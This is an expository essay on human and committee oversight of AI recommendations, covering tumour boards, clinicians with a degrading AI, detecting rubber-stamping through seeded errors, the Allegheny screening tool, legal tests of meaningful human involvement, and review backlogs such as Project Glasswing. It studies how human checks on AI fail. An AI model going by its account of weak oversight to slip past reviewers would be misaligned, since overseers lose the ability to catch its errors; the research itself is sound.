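The tiebreaker's skill matters a great deal. Berger and colleagues sorted people into thirds by their unaided accuracy. With a tiebreaker from the top third, the tree beat advice by 5.6 to 17 points, depending on the first person's skill. With one from the bottom third, it did one to three points worse than advice. A bank should therefore send disputed files to its best officers. Even these officers cannot correct a case where the first officer and the AI system agree on the wrong answer, because the tree, like any escalation, closes the case before it reaches them.

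### Physicians with a failing AI

A randomised trial published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026 was less encouraging about judging first. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes how 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI, whose reliability the researchers lowered in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. In the last block, the researchers deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues, and a physician could be right only by rejecting the AI's answer.

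One group of physicians had to form a view before seeing the AI's answer, a technique called cognitive forcing. In the last block they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for physicians who saw the AI's answer first. The groups were so small that some of this gap may be chance, but the trial showed no sign of the expected improvement.

The task covered a single diagnostic skill in a laboratory, 38% of the physicians were still in training, and the AI failed more abruptly than most real systems do. The trial also tested only individuals. Just 12.5% of the physicians volunteered that the AI had got worse, and 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly. If three such physicians sat on a panel and noticed the decline independently, at least one would mention it unprompted in

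1 − 0.875³ = 33%

of panels, and in 76% of panels if somebody asked. These figures are optimistic, because confusing cues could mislead the whole panel and some physicians may have agreed only because the question suggested a problem. Still, one member's warning can alert everyone else, which gives a panel an advantage in detecting a failing system that it does not have when it counts votes on a single case.

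### How both results can hold

In the tree, the first judgment counts as a vote that nobody can revise, whereas physicians in the heart-sound trial could abandon their first view after seeing the AI's answer. In the re-arrest and deepfake datasets, some of the people the tree outperformed had also answered first and then revised their answer after seeing the AI's advice. So the weaker method in those datasets also had people form a view first, and the tree improved on it by counting the human and AI judgments separately.

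The quality of the AI matters even more. Suppose a physician working alone is right 70% of the time throughout, and errors are unrelated. The tree would then perform as follows.

| AI reliability | One physician alone | Tree | First physician and AI disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 86.8% | 34% |
| 60% | 70% | 74.2% | 46% |
| 50% | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| 0% | 70% | 49% | 70% |

If the AI is always wrong, the tree reaches the right answer only when both physicians are right. On a yes-or-no question, the AI agrees with a first physician who is wrong, and the case closes. Separate judgments keep the AI from swaying people, but they also give it a vote, which does harm when the AI is wrong more often than right. The AI systems in the ten datasets were mostly accurate, so the datasets could not show this problem on the scale of the heart-sound trial.

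Recording first judgments would at least leave evidence of the decline. In the example, the rate of disagreement rises from 34% to 70% as the AI fails. A hospital could see that increase in its records even if none of its physicians had noticed anything wrong.

### Committees that decide before the AI

Cancer hospitals have tried a similar order with whole committees. A tumour board is a meeting of specialists, such as surgeons, oncologists and radiologists, who agree on a patient's treatment. Between 2016 and 2018, a board in Bengaluru, India, chose treatments for 1,000 cases of breast, lung and colorectal cancer. After each decision, it saw the recommendation of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system, along with the supporting evidence, and reviewed its decision. Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues report in *A prospective blinded study of 1000 cases* that the board changed 136 decisions,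 or 13.6%. The board said that Watson had provided evidence for newer treatments in 55% of these changes, a better personalised alternative in 30%, and new insights from patient data and clinical experience in 15%.

Somashekhar and colleagues call the 13.6% an "incremental advantage", but it measures Watson's influence on the board rather than any improvement in treatment. They report no patient outcomes. The board gave its own reasons for its changes, and no outside specialists compared the old and new decisions without knowing which one Watson had favoured. Some of the changes may have been errors that the board accepted from Watson. The study also had no comparison board that reviewed its cases again without an AI, and a second look alone would probably have changed some decisions.

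The board and Watson reportedly agreed on 92% of cases, which leaves about 80 disagreements, fewer than the 136 changes. It is unclear whether the 92% describes agreement before or after the changes. If it describes agreement afterwards and every change was towards Watson, the two originally disagreed on about 216 cases and the board changed its decision in 63% of them. If it describes agreement beforehand, the board must have changed at least 56 decisions that already agreed with Watson's.

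A systematic review, *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, found only one study, by Birsin, with figures on how often boards changed their minds. The AI and the board disagreed on about 30% of cases, and the board changed its recommendation in about half of these, or 15% of the total. All the changes were to adjuvant treatment (given after the main treatment) for stage II colon cancer. These boards were willing to reopen a decision they had already agreed on, unlike the pairs in Minson and Mueller's experiments, who gave outside estimates little weight. So even if an organisation asks its committee to decide first, the AI may still influence the final decision.

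### Tumour boards and language models

In Mainz, Germany, *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* (Buhr, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested two language models small enough to run on an ordinary laptop. The board discussed 17 patients as usual, without knowing in advance which cases the models had processed, and saw the models' recommendations only after it had decided. The ethics committee required this order so that the models would not influence the board's original decision. The committee allowed the board to change a decision only if a model raised a point that the board had overlooked or misjudged.

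The board changed one of 17 recommendations (6%). A model had flagged a secondary finding on a CT scan that nobody had followed up, and the board added a follow-up examination. This is better evidence of improvement than a change of treatment would be, because the board could check that the examination was missing. With only 17 patients, the true rate of change could be as high as 29%, so the result doesn't conflict with the 13.6% in Bengaluru.

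Board members rated the recommendations separately and found something potentially hazardous in 27% of ratings of one model's advice and 17% of ratings of the other's. The models had, for example, mistaken a diagnostic procedure for an operation to remove the tumour and failed to account for earlier radiotherapy. The board adopted none of this advice, which is encouraging, but the ratings include only the hazards that members noticed. The ethics committee's rule may also have helped, since it made the board's own view the default and required a specific reason for changing a decision. The COMPAS groups seem to have done the opposite when they used the machine's output to settle a tie.

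Most other studies measure only how often a model agrees with a board, and the rate depends heavily on how finely they define agreement. In *Large Language Model Versus Multidisciplinary Team*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that a version of ChatGPT matched the board in 119 of 125 pancreatic cancer cases (95%), but only on the broad category of initial treatment. In Mainz, one model agreed with the board in 16 of 17 cases on whether to aim for a cure, but in only six on the first choice of treatment. *Assessment of decision-making with locally run and web-based large language models* (2025) used 25 simulated cases and reported agreement of 84% for ChatGPT-4o and 92% for Llama 3.

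Measuring agreement also treats the board's answer as correct, so the AI can never score better than the board. A study in Hyderabad avoided this by comparing the merits of the two answers. According to ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?*, a board and ChatGPT assessed 106 cases in parallel. They agreed fully on 54.7%, partly on 33% and not at all on 12.3%. The partial agreements comprised 19.8% of all cases, in which ChatGPT's recommendation was judged better, and 13.2%, in which the board's was. None of these studies included a specialist deciding alone, so they cannot show whether a board handles an AI's advice better than one doctor would.

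### A language model as devil's advocate

A committee can also keep the usual order and assign someone to object. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues followed their COMPAS experiment with one in which a language model played devil's advocate in group decisions. According to *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025), the model argued against either the AI's recommendation or the group's majority opinion. Chiang and colleagues found some evidence that challenging the AI's recommendation could help groups rely on it more appropriately.

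The two kinds of challenge are often the same in practice, because most groups agree with the AI most of the time. They differ when a group has already rejected the AI's advice. In the original COMPAS results, this difference could matter in an average of 28 out of 100 cases. Groups rejected 14 wrong predictions and 14 correct ones, and accepted 29 wrong predictions and 43 correct ones.

| What the group had decided | Cases | Effect of challenging the AI | Effect of challenging the majority |
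|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong prediction | 29 | Gives the group a chance to catch the error | Gives the group a chance to catch the error |
| Rejected a wrong prediction | 14 | Supports the group's correct decision | Pushes the group back towards the error |
| Accepted a correct prediction | 43 | Pushes the group towards a false override | Pushes the group towards a false override |
| Rejected a correct prediction | 14 | Supports the false override | Gives the group a chance to undo it |

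Either way, 43 of the 100 objections would point towards the right answer. Challenging the AI is better for an organisation that cares mainly about catching errors, because the challenger never argues against a correction the group has already made. Challenging the majority also gives the group a chance to reconsider false overrides. But a group that gave in to every objection would be wrong more often than before, so neither kind of challenge helps unless members can tell good objections from bad ones. The COMPAS groups had shown little ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

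An AI that objects may still make it easier for people to speak. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior group member said the AI's objections had made them feel less isolated: "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." The effect on decisions was subtle, however, and another junior member thought that if the outcome was the same, deciding without the AI took less energy. The study hypothesizes that moderate challenge improves decisions and satisfaction while too much overloads the group, but it did not measure this.

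The limits on what the objector may say also matter. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups choose between job applicants, and the model is instructed to identify the current consensus and challenge it "gently but clearly". It must argue for a rival candidate in at most 75 words, keep to factual differences and invent nothing. It may not claim that one attribute matters more than another, and it must leave attributes out if the group has not discussed any yet. On a credit committee, a model with these instructions could return to the insurer's letter after members had mentioned it and moved on, but it would probably not raise the letter if nobody had mentioned it.

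### One dissenter among several AI advisers

An organisation can also get disagreement by consulting several AI systems. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) showed 348 people advice from one, three or five AI advisers. Participants predicted a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They first gave their own answer, then read each adviser's prediction and explanation before making a final decision. Every adviser was a simple decision tree that was right on 35 of 50 test cases.

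People were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but five brought no further improvement. When the advisers agreed strongly, people relied on them too much. A single dissent reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people and made them worse at deciding when to follow the advice.

People had reason to be cautious even when the advisers agreed. All the trees had been trained on the same 500 past cases, so they probably shared some errors, although Tsuchiya and Baba had chosen trees whose predictions varied.

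The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of dissent. Tsuchiya and Baba controlled the number of advisers, but agreement within a panel depended on the case. Advisers presumably split more often on difficult cases, where people might behave differently even without dissent. A better test would show the same case to two groups of people, one with a dissenting adviser and one without.

The tree's prediction really did differ from the others, so its dissent gave some reason to doubt them. A devil's advocate, however, objects in every case. Once people know this, only its arguments, not the fact that it objected, can give them reason to think the recommendation is wrong.

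Each participant worked alone, so the study shows only how one person responds to a panel of AI systems. In a committee, a single dissenting AI might encourage a doubtful member to speak. It might also have no effect if the other members quickly agreed that three systems out of four must be right.

### Spoken and written answers

Members can still hide their doubts from colleagues. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, measured how often this happens. They gave 165 people in Russia 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. In one group, each participant joined a video call with six others, who were secretly following a script. Four of them answered before the participant, and in 12 of the dilemmas all four gave an answer that most people would reject. The participant answered aloud and then filled in an individual form.

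In this group, 56% of the spoken answers differed markedly from the written ones. Participants had heard the same opinions before giving both answers, so hearing them had evidently changed what participants were willing to say more than what they believed. One interviewee said they feared judgement and "some kind of social punishment". A chair who counted only the spoken answers would have badly misjudged what participants thought.

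Two other groups heard the scripted answers from a recording with a robotic voice, which they thought was an AI. When the voice gave only its answer, 0.8% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% when it also gave a short justification. One participant asked, "What is AI going to do to me?" People apparently felt little need to please a machine.

The AI that gave reasons still moved people's answers about as far as the human majority did, and significantly further than the AI that gave none. The spoken and written answers of people who heard the AI's reasons matched, so they seem to have accepted its reasoning, whereas many in the human group had only pretended to agree.

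The comparison is not quite even, because participants faced six people in one group and a single AI voice in the others. Moral dilemmas also have no agreed answer, so the experiment measures conformity, not error. A committee where all but one member agree on question after question is an extreme case. In ordinary committees, fewer members would have to hide their opinion, and the gap between spoken and written answers would presumably be smaller.

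For group review of AI advice, the difference between the two kinds of influence matters more than the exact percentages. If a credit committee collects written votes, even after the discussion, it can reveal doubts that members would not voice, but not doubts that the AI system's explanation has already removed.

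## Telling real review from rubber-stamping

Rubber-stamping means approving a recommendation without a check that could have changed the decision. In a committee's written votes, it looks the same as careful approval, because the votes record what each member decided but not whether anyone opened the file. Many organisations try to detect it using the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject. If a bank's officers overrule 0.1% of the AI system's recommendations, the system may be right 99.9% of the time and the officers may have caught every error, or they may have approved nearly everything without reading it.

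### One total, two readings

Suppose the system makes 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and a committee overrules 15. The override rate is 1.5% in both columns of this table.

| | All 15 overrides were right | All 15 overrides were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught (of 20) | 15 | 0 |
| Correct advice overruled (of 980) | 0 | 15 |
| Catch rate | 75% | 0% |
| Wrong decisions in total | 5 | 35 |

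The AI system alone would have made 20 wrong decisions, so a committee that made 15 overrides could have removed three quarters of the errors or nearly doubled them. The second column is plausible, because a committee that chose its 15 files at random would miss all 20 errors about 74% of the time.

The override rate limits the catch rate, since a committee that overrides the system on 15 of 1,000 files cannot catch more than 15 errors. If an outside audit found that the system was wrong on 200 of those files, the committee would have caught at most 7.5% of the errors. The override rate is therefore informative only if the bank has another way to find out how often the system errs.

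### Better tests, from weakest to strongest

A log of the time spent on each case can reveal reviews that were too fast to be real, such as four seconds on a 40-page application. A long time is much weaker evidence that a review was real. In the Berlin circuit-board experiment, students helped by a robot searched for as long as students working alone but apparently missed more defects. A quick decision can also be sound if the case is easy.

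Written reasons are better evidence of real review if they mention something that wasn't in the system's output. An officer who writes "burst pipe, see insurer's letter on page 30" has opened the bakery's file, while one who writes "agree with risk assessment" may not have. But stock phrases spread quickly, and a language model can write a plausible paragraph about a file that no person has read. Many rules, such as Pennsylvania's parole guidelines, also require reasons only for departing from the recommendation, which makes agreeing quicker. A bank could correct this by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where the officer agreed.

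Separating overrides by whether the AI system was right directly measures the catch rate and the false overrides. This requires knowing the outcomes, but a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The list of known errors may also be incomplete, most likely missing the ones that nobody caught, which inflates the catch rate. And with only 20 known errors, a measured catch rate of 75% has a margin of error of about 19 points either way.

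Withholding recommendations at random shows how much they influence people. Suppose a bank's officers agree with 98% of the recommendations they see, and the bank hides the recommendation on a random tenth of files. If their decisions still match 96% of the hidden recommendations, they would reach nearly all of the same answers on their own. If the match falls to 70%, seeing the recommendation changes the decision in more than a quarter of cases. Pennsylvania's late forecasts created a similar test by accident, though the cases weren't selected at random. A high match can still mislead when most files have the same answer, because an officer who approves every application will match a system that approves 95% of them 95% of the time.

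A good system should change some decisions, so its influence alone isn't evidence of error. Researchers can find out whether the changes helped by tracking outcomes. In a study by Grimon and Mills, child-protection workers had access to a risk score on randomly chosen cases. Access reduced the number of children admitted to hospital with injuries, according to Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. The workers evidently used the score well overall, but the result doesn't show how often they caught its mistakes.

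### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a recommendation known to be wrong that is placed among real ones. The bank could take an old application from a business that repaid its loan, attach "recommended decline", and count how often reviewers reject the advice. This is the strongest of the tests because the bank knows the right answer and can count the errors reviewers miss as well as those they catch.

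Airports have used the method for decades under the name threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener flags or misses the threat, a message appears revealing that it was fictional. The software keeps a score for each screener. The fictional threats also keep screeners alert, since someone who would otherwise go years without seeing a bomb sees one regularly. The measured catch rate may therefore hold only while the seeding continues.

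Projected images test only the person at the screen. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests covered the whole checkpoint, including body scanners and hand searches. A bank can likewise seed one officer's queue or send a seeded file through the entire committee, but only the second method tests group review.

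The margin of error for a catch rate c measured with n seeded errors is about

1.96 × √(c(1 − c) / n).

For a catch rate of 50% and a margin of ten percentage points, n is 96, so a bank needs about 100 seeded errors. A margin of five points requires about 385. If a committee catches 60% of errors and a single officer catches 50%, the bank would have to give each of them nearly 400 seeded errors to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. A committee that handles 50 files a week, one of them seeded, would take about two years to review 100 seeded files.

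The seeded errors must also resemble real ones. If a bank builds them only from mistakes its staff have already noticed, it will leave out the ones persuasive enough to go unnoticed, and its committee will look better at catching errors than it is. Someone must also remove each seeded file before the decision on it takes effect.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, once had much the same effect as seeding. The county, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a telephone hotline for reports of child neglect and abuse. A call screener listens to the report, looks up the family's records and recommends whether to send an investigator, and a supervisor reviews the recommendation. The county makes more than 80 of these decisions a day, according to its *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024).

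Since August 2016, screeners have also seen a score from 1 to 20 produced by the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. It estimates the risk that the family will have further serious contact with child-protection services, such as a court placing a child in foster care. If the score for placement risk is 18 or more, the tool flags the call for investigation, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close it. Investigators never see the score, so it cannot influence what they find.

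For some time after the launch, database queries wrongly returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs. Most of the resulting errors were small, but the tool wrongly flagged some calls and failed to flag many dangerous ones. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done.

| Calls | Share that staff sent for investigation |
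|---|---|
| All calls the tool flagged | 66% |
| Calls it flagged by mistake | 57% |
| Calls shown a score of 11 to 15 that should have been higher | Almost 60% |
| Other calls shown a score of 11 to 15 | About 30% |

Staff coped well with scores that were too low. They investigated calls with these scores about twice as often as other calls that showed the same score on the screen, and investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families, compared with 15% for the other calls. When the correct score would have triggered a flag, staff were about equally likely to investigate the call whatever score they saw, even if it was more than 12 points too low.

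The results for mistaken flags were weaker. Staff rejected 43% of them, compared with 34% of all flags. With only about 40 mistaken flags, the 43% has a margin of error of about 15 points, so staff may not have distinguished wrong flags from right ones at all.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), by the same researchers, used the same data to compare calls whose correct scores were similar, adjusting for the type of allegation, the month and the screener. Calls with a mistaken flag had about 2.4 times the odds of being investigated, and investigators were less likely to find that those families needed services. Neither result met the researchers' strict standard of significance, but both suggest commission errors. The two papers are compatible because staff could have doubted mistaken flags more than correct ones and still investigated families they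 would otherwise have left alone.

The supervisor's role may explain why staff corrected low scores more reliably than false flags. A screener could recommend investigating a low-scoring call without special approval, but two people had to agree to close a flagged one. The data include only final decisions, so they cannot show how many flags supervisors upheld that screeners wanted to reject.

The fault also depended partly on the family's circumstances. Fogliato and colleagues found that calls scored too low were riskier than their correct scores suggested, and some may have sounded alarming on the telephone. Staff clearly did not follow the score blindly, but they may have made the right decision without noticing that the score was wrong.

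De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could still see the original records, which were correct even when the score was not, and that many had learned the job before the tool existed. The second advantage fades as those staff leave. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced screeners' decisions followed the score more closely than those of colleagues who had worked without it. Screeners also had little chance to learn from mistakes because they did not hear what happened to the families.

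### Later studies of the Allegheny tool

Researchers disagree about whether the tool made screening fairer. Fogliato and colleagues found that staff investigated calls about Black children nine percentage points more often than other calls, both before and after the launch. If the tool had chosen the same number of calls by itself, the gap would have been 15 points, so human review kept the gap from widening. *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* (2023), by the human-rights data group HRDAG, also reports bias in the tool.

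Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom helped to develop the tool, found a larger benefit. Using referrals from 2010 to 2019, they estimate that the tool narrowed the gap in investigations between Black and white children by 3.3 points, from about 11. By their measure, unnecessary investigations and missed cases both fell. Their data run almost two years longer than those of Fogliato and colleagues and include later versions of the tool, which may explain the different results. The gap narrowed mostly among high-risk calls, where investigation was the default, so the improvement may be due more to that default than to careful review of each score.

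The evidence on consistency is also mixed. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) examined 11 screeners who had handled many calls before and after the tool's launch, and found no sign that they had become more consistent. But Rittenhouse and colleagues found that racial disparities varied less between screeners after the launch.

### Where approval was almost automatic

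Review in Poland's job centres, where some managers forbade overrides, came much closer to rubber-stamping. Clerks entered jobseekers' answers into a computer, which scored each answer from 0 to 8 and assigned the person to one of three profiles. About a third of jobseekers fell into the third profile, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, and they could apply for very little help. Jędrzej Niklas reported for AlgorithmWatch in 2019 that clerks changed the profile in fewer than one case in 100.

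The clerks' opinions make it hard to read that figure as approval. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) cites an official evaluation in which 44% of job-centre staff called the tool useless in their daily work. Some adjusted a profile to suit what the jobseeker wanted. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that clerks were reluctant to override the result and worked around it instead. If a clerk enters a different answer to get a better profile, no override appears in the statistics. The official rate therefore understates how often clerks resisted the tool, though it doesn't show whether their corrections were right.

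In Spain, police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, the system returns a risk level, and the woman's protection depends largely on that level. The officer may raise the level but not lower it. According to a 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation, officers kept the system's risk level in about 95% of cases.

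The New York Times reported in 2024 that, of 98 killings in a judicial review, 55 were of women VioGén had rated at negligible or low risk. These deaths show that serious errors got through, but not how many errors officers caught. Most women in the system have low ratings, so many killings would fall in that group even if the ratings were reasonable and officers checked each one. Seeded cases, or a second officer rating a sample of women without seeing the score, would be far more informative than the 95% figure.

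The case of the US health insurer Cigna is clearer because the review times alone are strong evidence of rubber-stamping. ProPublica reported in 2023 that software flagged claims whose diagnosis did not match the insurer's list of accepted tests and treatments, and that company doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna replied that the system sped up payment for routine, low-cost procedures and that nobody went without care because the reviews took place after treatment. This may justify automating the decision, but 1.2 seconds is still too short for a medical review.

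In all three cases, one clerk, officer or doctor usually handled the recommendation alone. Allegheny County comes closest to group review, but the records do not separate the screener's judgment from the supervisor's. The figures therefore do not show whether a committee would have caught more errors. Members might read each file more carefully because it would be embarrassing to vote on one they clearly had not read. Or one member might read the file while the others approve her conclusion, so that only one person has reviewed it. Meeting minutes and the length of the discussion would not show which had happened. Researchers could find out by planting the same errors in the queues of single officers and of whole committees, and having committee members record their votes before talking.

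### Meaningful human involvement in law

European data protection law makes rubber-stamping a legal problem as well as a practical one. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 say that an organisation cannot avoid the rule by having someone review decisions only as a formality. Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

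In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score in deciding whether to offer a contract. Adding a loan officer who nearly always follows the score therefore does not avoid the rules on automated decisions.

Britain now defines the test in statute. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act permits more automated decisions than the GDPR does, except where they use sensitive data such as health records. For most decisions, the definition therefore determines whether people are entitled to safeguards,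 including the right to have a human intervene and to contest the result.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of almost €825 million against Uber for deactivating drivers' accounts by fully automated means and failing to inform them properly. Hennis (2026) reports in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* that Uber is appealing and says people are now involved in these decisions. Hennis, who writes for a compliance consultancy, advises companies to check that reviewers have authority, know the reasons for each flag, have time to disagree, and overrule the system often enough to show that they can. That last suggestion runs into the problem with override rates, because honest reviewers of a very accurate system will seldom overrule it. Seeded errors would let reviewers show that they can overrule the system without rejecting good advice.

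Neither law sets a minimum number of reviewers, unlike Article 14(5) of the AI Act. Five committee members who approve a list without reading it would presumably fail the test, just as one clerk would, while a single officer who studies each file could pass.

### Can oversight rules do harm?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that such rules can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies and found that they assume people can reliably detect and correct an algorithm's errors, which the evidence suggests they cannot. The promise of oversight makes a flawed system look acceptable, so an agency can adopt it with a false sense of security. When the system harms somebody, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the mistake. Rules that apply only to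 solely automated decisions also reward an agency for adding a nominal reviewer.

The best evidence that people can review algorithmic recommendations well comes from Allegheny County, where Fogliato and colleagues studied trained staff making real decisions and concluded that human discretion can reduce the harm from algorithmic errors. Those staff had the original records, had experience of working without a score, and were free to disagree with it, at least when it was low. The result supports oversight under those conditions, but it is weak evidence for oversight by a clerk whose manager forbids overrides.

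Defenders of the legal test can also answer that the word "meaningful" is there to exclude nominal reviewers. That answer is sound in principle but hard to apply, because a regulator has to tell a real review from a fake one, and the records organisations usually keep, such as signatures and override rates, are poor evidence of either.

Some in industry share Green's doubts but draw a different conclusion. In *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, Hembree (2026) reports that Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, says people who must repeatedly approve an AI agent's actions start well but soon do the job poorly. Amazon prefers automatic limits on what agents can do, with a named person responsible for the results. Hembree points out that Amazon also sells AI agents, which are worth less to customers if a person must approve every step. Holding someone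 responsible afterward may encourage people to design a system carefully, but it doesn't stop a particular wrong decision from reaching the person it affects.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, to produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works, and to obtain public approval before they begin. Poland's experience supports him on the need for checks above the individual reviewer. Almost half of the staff thought the profiling tool was useless, yet it stayed in use until after the country's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it in 2018. Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to show that review committees catch the system's errors before offering one as a safeguard. If it claimed that committees do this better than a single reviewer, it would have to test both.

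## What the wait costs

An organisation testing whether its committee catches more errors than a single reviewer also has to count the time the committee takes. How long a case waits depends heavily on the reviewers' spare capacity and only partly on how long each review takes.

### Why delay grows suddenly

In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from a case's arrival to its decision is

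1 / (capacity − arrivals),

with both measured in cases per week. The table applies this to a panel that can handle 20 cases a week.

| Cases arriving per week | Spare capacity | Average time per case | Cases waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 0.2 weeks | 3 |
| 19 | 1 | 1 week | 19 |
| 19.8 | 0.2 | 5 weeks | 99 |

A rise from 15 to 19 cases a week makes the wait five times as long, and a further rise of only 4% multiplies it by five again. This happens because cases arrive unevenly. A panel can't use a quiet week to decide cases that haven't come in yet, and it can clear the backlog from a busy week only with its spare capacity. Ten extra cases take about two weeks to clear when the panel has room for five more a week, but about 50 weeks when it has room for 0.2.

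The formula assumes that cases arrive at random around a steady average rate, that review times also vary at random, and that the panel takes cases one at a time in order of arrival. If every review took the same amount of time, the average time a case spends with a nearly full panel would be about half as long. A committee that meets once a week adds about half a week, however few cases it has. If more than 20 cases arrive a week, the formula no longer applies and the backlog keeps growing. A rise of about 50%, like the one in arbitrations when an AI replaced the second breast-screening reader, would take this panel from 15 cases a week to 23.

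Group review also uses up capacity. Suppose two loan officers can each review 20 files a week, and 19 arrive each week. If they split the files, each officer receives 9.5, and the average time from arrival to decision is 1 / (20 − 9.5) = 0.095 weeks, or about half a working day. If they must review every file together, the average is 1 / (20 − 19) = 1 week, about ten times as long, although each file takes only twice as much work.

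### Software flaws waiting for a human check

In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its Claude models to find security flaws in software. Much of this software is open source, meaning that anyone can read and reuse the code, and its maintainers are often volunteers. Normally, an outside security firm first reproduces each flaw and judges whether it is real and how serious it is. The maintainers then make their own judgment and write a fix. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for November 2, 2026:

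| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models had found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by an outside firm | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by the firm | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after the firm's review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The longest queue is for the first check. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) put the number of candidate vulnerabilities at more than 29,000 in early October, and people had reviewed about 6,000 of them in six months. At that pace, reviewing the candidates still waiting in November would take more than two years even if the models found nothing new, and they had found roughly 9,000 more in less than a month.

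VulnCheck's critical review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), used Anthropic's ledger, which tracks individual flaws. Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed, only 15 more than in September, although it had added 11,813 findings since then. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that a further 4,866 had gone to maintainers. The ledger gives details of a flaw only when its disclosure period ends, which may explain why it shows fewer fixes than the dashboard. Maintainers had fixed only 4% of the reported flaws by the ledger's count, or 12% by the dashboard's.

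Neither figure shows how long maintainers took to judge the reports. About 3,000 flaws had an acknowledgement but no patch. An acknowledgement means only that a maintainer replied, so some of these flaws still needed a judgment and others a fix. Many reports were also recent, since the total in May was 1,596, less than a third of the November figure (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*).

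VulnCheck also argues that flaws left waiting are more likely to be found and fixed by somebody else, and cites the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as evidence. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. The duplicates therefore show that the models, rather than outsiders, had found the same bugs more than once, which added to the reviewers' work.

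### Judging and fixing at curl

The two kinds of delay are easier to tell apart in the records of curl, a data-transfer tool built into phones, cars and servers. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and still leads it, writes in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that several members of its seven-person security team assess each report, which takes from a few hours to several days. The fix for an ordinary flaw goes out with the next release, up to eight weeks later, so judging reports faster would often do little to protect users sooner. The team can release a fix sooner when a flaw is serious. In October 2026 it released a version a few weeks early because of one report, as Stenberg explains in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026).

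Judging reports mainly takes up the team's working time. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg estimated that each report took three or four people half an hour to three hours each. The project then received about two reports a week. About a fifth were "AI slop", worthless text from a language model, and about 5% of all reports described a real vulnerability.

Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that those worthless reports have almost disappeared since spring 2026, but the team now has a much larger number of accurate ones to judge. The project closed to vulnerability reports throughout July 2026 to give its maintainers a rest. For a time in October, about ten arrived every day (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week, October 24, 2026*). If three people each spend half an hour on every report, ten reports a day take 15 hours of work, compared with five hours if one person judges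 each report. Some team members had only about three hours a week for curl. The surge then eased, with eight new reports in the week covered by *Daniel's week, November 21, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026), none of them a real vulnerability.

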